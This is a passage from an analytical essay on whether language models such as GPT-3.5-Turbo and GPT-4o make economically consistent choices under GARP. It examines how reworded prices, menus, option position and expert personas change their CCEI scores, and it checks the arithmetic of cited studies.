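In the standard format, the mean CCEIs were all at least 0.997 and the correlations were all below −0.95. When the same budgets were put differently, GPT's social choices were slightly less consistent than those of random choosers, who average a CCEI of about 0.72 on budgets of this kind. In the other three domains, its score was about 60% of the way from the random average to a perfect score, compared with 99% in the standard format.

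In three of the four domains, GPT's correlation between relative price and relative quantity was less negative than the average for random choices, which is roughly −0.4. In the social domain, GPT tended to buy relatively more of a good when its relative price was higher.

The model could do the necessary arithmetic. It answered the comprehension questions correctly in the new wording too, and in a sample reply it worked out that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar return 72 dollars. Rounding doesn't explain the drop either, because giving 1/M to two decimals in the prompts changes a price by at most 0.5%.

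People were also less consistent with the reworded prices, significantly so in the risk and time domains, but their scores dropped less than GPT's. Their scores also dropped less than GPT's with the menus. In Chen and colleagues' regressions, GPT's scores dropped by 0.127 more than people's in one format and 0.138 more in the other. GPT's drops averaged about 0.15 across the four domains, which suggests that people's scores dropped by about 0.01 to 0.03.

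The low scores also show that the budgets can detect violations in at least some choices this model was likely to make. GPT's high scores in the standard format therefore depend on how it responded to that wording, and the design did not force them. They may still have been easy to achieve, because the model chose different points on the budget lines when the prices were reworded.

### What could the model have been doing?

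Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT may split its points evenly when the wording is unfamiliar, because texts about dividing things often mention a "50-50 split". This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always splits its points evenly has a CCEI of 1 and a correlation of −1 on any set of budgets. GPT must often have split its points unevenly, in ways that did not follow the returns.

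Another possibility, which Chen and colleagues did not test, is that GPT kept dividing its points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt. In the standard format, this rule gives more points to the better deal, and it fits the preferences they estimated for GPT there. With reworded prices, it gives more points to the worse deal. If the returns are 1 and 0.5, the prompt shows 1 and 2, and the model puts 33⅓ points into A and 66⅔ into B. It then gets 33⅓ units of each good. The rule always leads to equal quantities in this wording, since both goods come out at

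100/(1/M + 1/N) units.

Choosing equal quantities only just satisfies GARP. On mirror-image budgets, shifting any more spending to the more expensive good causes a violation, so rounding can lower the score. Suppose the prices are (1, 3) in one round and (3, 1) in another. Equal quantities require spending 25 points on the cheaper good and 75 on the other. If the model answers 20 and 80 in both rounds instead, it gets (20, 26.7) and (26.7, 20). Each bundle would have cost 86.7 points in the other round, so the CCEI is 0.867.

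A model that aimed for equal quantities but answered in multiples of ten could therefore score around 0.9 with a correlation near zero, much as GPT did for risk and time. The social choices need a different explanation, because a positive correlation implies a stronger tilt towards the more expensive good. Anyone with the raw data could test the equal-quantities rule by comparing GPT's points on A in each round with 100N/(M + N), the amount the rule predicts for the reworded prices.

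### Mixing both wordings in one run

A model that follows the displayed numbers exactly would pass GARP in either wording. An analyst who tested the two wordings separately would find two perfect scores, although the model spends most of its points on the better deal in one wording and on the worse deal in the other. The contradiction appears only when both kinds of round are in the same run:

| Wording | Returns | Numbers in the prompt | Points to A and B | Bundle | Cost at the other round's prices |
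|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per unit | (1, 0.5) | 1 and 2 | 33.3 and 66.7 | (33.3, 33.3) | 98.4 |
| Units per point | (0.94, 0.53) | 0.94 and 0.53 | 63.9 and 36.1 | (60.1, 19.1) | 98.3 |

Each bundle was affordable with points to spare when the model chose the other, so the two choices violate GARP.

The CCEI of this pair is 0.984, which would still meet the usual threshold of 0.95. The contradiction is larger with other budgets. With returns of 1 and 0.1 in the reworded format, the rule gives 9.1 units of each good. With returns of 0.5 and 0.16 in the standard format, it gives 37.9 units of A and 3.9 of B. The first bundle would have cost 75 points in the second round, and the second bundle would have cost 76.7 points in the first, so the CCEI is 0.767, not far above the average for random choosers.

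A model could pass the mixed test by weighing the goods and ignoring the wording, or by converting every price to the same form and then applying a fixed rule. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a model weighs the goods, but it does exclude rules that depend on how the prompt states the prices.

For consistency tests in general, Andrews also recommends generating the formal problem first, writing several descriptions of it, and counting any violation between descriptions. For a budget test, the analyst can draw 25 different budgets and randomly assign one of two wordings to each. If 13 budgets get one wording and 12 get the other, 156 of the 300 pairs compare choices across wordings.

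Giving the same budget in both wordings is less useful for a GARP test, because two different answers to the same budget don't violate GARP by themselves. At returns of 1 and 0.5, for example, the rule puts 66⅔ points into A in the standard wording and 33⅓ in the other, which is a large change. Repeated budgets are better for comparing the two allocations directly, which needs no index.

A low mixed score could come from two consistent rules, one for each wording, or from erratic choices in both. The analyst should also score each wording separately, each with as many rounds as the mixed run, because shorter runs are easier to pass.

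### Can a menu cause or hide violations?

In the menu condition, GPT chose one of 11 options in each round instead of dividing the points itself.

| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Correlation of relative quantity with relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.843 | 51% | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.780 | 55% | −0.533 |

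The preprint's formula for the options seems to contain a misprint. It gives option i as 10(i − 1)M units of A and 100 − 10(i − 1)N units of B. With returns of 1 and 0.5, option 11 would then be 100 units of A and 50 of B, which together cost 200 points. Chen and colleagues say that the options come from the budget line, so the amount of B should presumably be (100 − 10(i − 1))N. One of their comprehension questions supports this reading, since it mentions an option of 72 dollars from A and 2 from B, which is what 90 and 10 points buy at returns of 0.8 and 0.2. The menu would then run in ten-point steps from everything in B to everything in A, but anyone who reuses the data should confirm this first.

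Such a menu can make someone with stable preferences violate GARP. Suppose they rank (35, 32) above (30, 35), and (30, 35) above (40, 30).

- At returns of 1 and 0.5, the menu offers (30, 35) and (40, 30) but nothing between them. The chooser takes (30, 35), although (35, 32) would have cost only 99 points.
- At returns of 0.7 and 0.64, the chooser takes (35, 32), although (30, 35) would have cost only 97.5 points.

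The analyst counts (35, 32) as rejected in the first of these rounds, but it was not on the menu.

Ten-point steps can lower the CCEI by only a limited amount, however. If a rejected bundle would have left at least ten points unspent, we can round its points on A up to the next multiple of ten and put the rest into B. The result is on the menu and has at least as much A and more B, so a chooser with stable preferences must have preferred something on the menu to the rejected bundle. Every violation cycle by such a chooser therefore includes at least one choice where the rejected bundle would have left less than ten points unspent, which keeps the CCEI above 0.90. Between 32% and 55% of GPT's runs scored below 0.90, so the gaps between the options can't explain those scores.

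Menus can also hide inconsistency. If a model's preferred amount for the same budget varies between 66 and 74 points, it will choose the 70-point option every time.

Menus need their own random benchmark, in which a simulated chooser picks each of the 11 options with equal probability. On mirror-image budgets with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), this chooser violates GARP 13% of the time, compared with 11% for one that picks at random from anywhere on the line. The average of 0.72 for random choosers on budget lines is therefore only a rough guide to the menu scores.

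### Position and irrelevant options

Chen and colleagues found many more all-or-nothing choices with menus. They suggest that GPT tended to choose the first or last option because "all or nothing" is a common phrase in texts about options. If the menu lists the options in order, the first and last each put all the points into one good. A model that always chose the first option would score a perfect 1, because it would always spend everything on B. A model that switched between the first and last options at random would do badly. On the mirror-image budgets, it would put everything into the more expensive good in both rounds a quarter of the time, which gives a CCEI of 0.5.

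*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured position effects directly in twelve newer models. Each model chose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. In some menus, both letters stood for the same portfolio. GPT-4o still chose one letter more than 99% of the time on average, while Llama-3.1-8B's split was about 58% to 42%. Six of the seven models with public weights favoured the option listed first.

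The same experiment tested whether adding an irrelevant option affects choices. The added portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the original two, so it should not change the odds of choosing one of them over the other. On an index of this change, 1 means the odds stayed the same and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. The average was 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Gemma 4.

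The models' rankings were mostly transitive, but this result comes from averaging each menu with a version that lists the two portfolios in the opposite order, which removes the position effect. A budget test that shows every menu in only one order does not correct for this effect.

Position affects choices most when two options are almost equally good, as neighbouring options on a budget menu often are. Suppose a chooser maximises √a + √b at returns of 1 and 0.5, and so does best by putting 66⅔ points into A. Choosing the 50-point or 80-point option instead wastes less than 3% of the budget, while putting everything into A wastes 33% and everything into B 67%. A slight preference for certain positions would therefore hardly affect the CCEI. To produce scores as low as GPT-3.5-Turbo's, a position effect must be strong enough to make the model choose much worse options.

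An analyst can reduce the problem by shuffling the options in every round, as Seror did with his moral questions, so that a model that always picks the first option no longer gets a perfect score. Showing each menu in both original and reverse order would reveal how often position decides the answer.

Fine-tuning may help too. *The Innate Economic Preferences* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B towards a chosen attitude to risk made it almost indifferent between identical options. But the effect of irrelevant options became smaller in one fine-tuned version and larger in another.

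### Do later models still depend on the format?

Wang and colleagues also varied the answer format and the type of dialogue. In their standard procedure, the four models answered one question at a time and divided the points freely. One variation put all 25 questions in a single prompt. Another kept the questions separate but had the models choose from 21 options in five-point steps. The table gives the mean CCEIs, with the change from the standard procedure in brackets.

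| Model | Risk, one prompt | Risk, menu | Social, one prompt | Social, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.999 (−0.001) | 1.000 (0) | 1.000 (+0.006) | 0.996 (+0.002) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 (0) | 1.000 (0) | 1.000 (+0.001) | 0.994 (−0.005) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.739 (−0.241) | 0.902 (−0.078) | 0.889 (−0.105) | 0.916 (−0.078) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 (−0.112) | 0.853 (−0.100) | 0.756 (−0.212) | 0.936 (−0.032) |

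The two large models did almost equally well in every format, while both small models did significantly worse with the single prompt and with the menus. Qwen2.5-7B's risk score of 0.739 is close to the average for random choosers on the 2023 budgets. The menus themselves can't explain the small models' scores, because by the earlier argument any chooser with stable preferences would have a CCEI above 0.95 with five-point steps, and all four menu averages for the small models are below that.

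Wang and colleagues conclude that the progress from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o eliminated the drop in scores caused by menus. Their menus had smaller steps than those given to GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo's average of 0.843 on risk menus and GPT-4o's 1.000 is too large for step size to be the main reason. They do not report a variation with reworded prices, which produced GPT-3.5-Turbo's lowest score, so their results don't show whether later models have overcome that weakness too.

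They suggest that a single prompt hurts small models because it gives them less support for reasoning step by step. The standard procedure may also help because the model can copy its earlier answers, which stay in the conversation. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would test this. If a small model's score dropped there too, its consistency in the standard procedure would depend partly on copying its earlier answers.

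Smaller changes to the prompt also had some effect. Adding a worked example changed scores in the social domain but not in the risk domain, and Qwen2.5-7B became less consistent as the hypothetical stakes rose. Wang and colleagues recommend separate questions and open answers for future experiments. This format makes comparisons with people easier, but a researcher who uses only the format in which models do best will overestimate their consistency in other formats.

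### Expert roles

Personas had no significant effect on the CCEI of these four models, but they did affect the models' choices in four economic games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed 36% of the average decisions compared in these games. The share was 48% for occupations and 26% for characteristics such as age and gender. A persona may therefore change a model's preferences without making them less consistent.

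Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite for expert roles. He gave budget tasks to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and assigned the roles through its system instructions. The mean CCEI was 0.127 for a biotechnology expert and 0.298 for an economist. Two versions of a basic agent without specialist knowledge averaged 0.916 and 0.850. Wen attributes the experts' low scores to their concentrating on the priorities of their own field, such as safety, at the expense of overall consistency. But GARP permits any stable priorities, so a biotechnology expert who spent the whole budget on safety every time would get a perfect score.

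The numbers are also doubtful. Wen lists 88 GARP violations for the biotechnology expert. If this means 88 of the 100 runs, the 12 runs that passed contribute 0.12 to the mean, and the other 88 must average about 0.008. That is impossible with returns between 0.1 and 1, the range that Chen and colleagues used, because no bundle could cost less than a tenth of the budget in another round. Wen also lists a mean of 0.873 for GPT with only 3 violations and attributes this to Chen and colleagues. If 97 of 100 runs pass, the mean must be at least 0.97, and the standard-format means that Chen and colleagues reported were higher still.

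The score of 0.298 for the economist role is possible, but it is so far below the random average that the agent would have had to favour the worse deal systematically. A mistake in converting the answers into prices and bundles could also produce such a low score. The 112 persona comparisons by Wang and colleagues are better evidence about the effect of roles, although none of their four models was a reasoning model like o1-mini.
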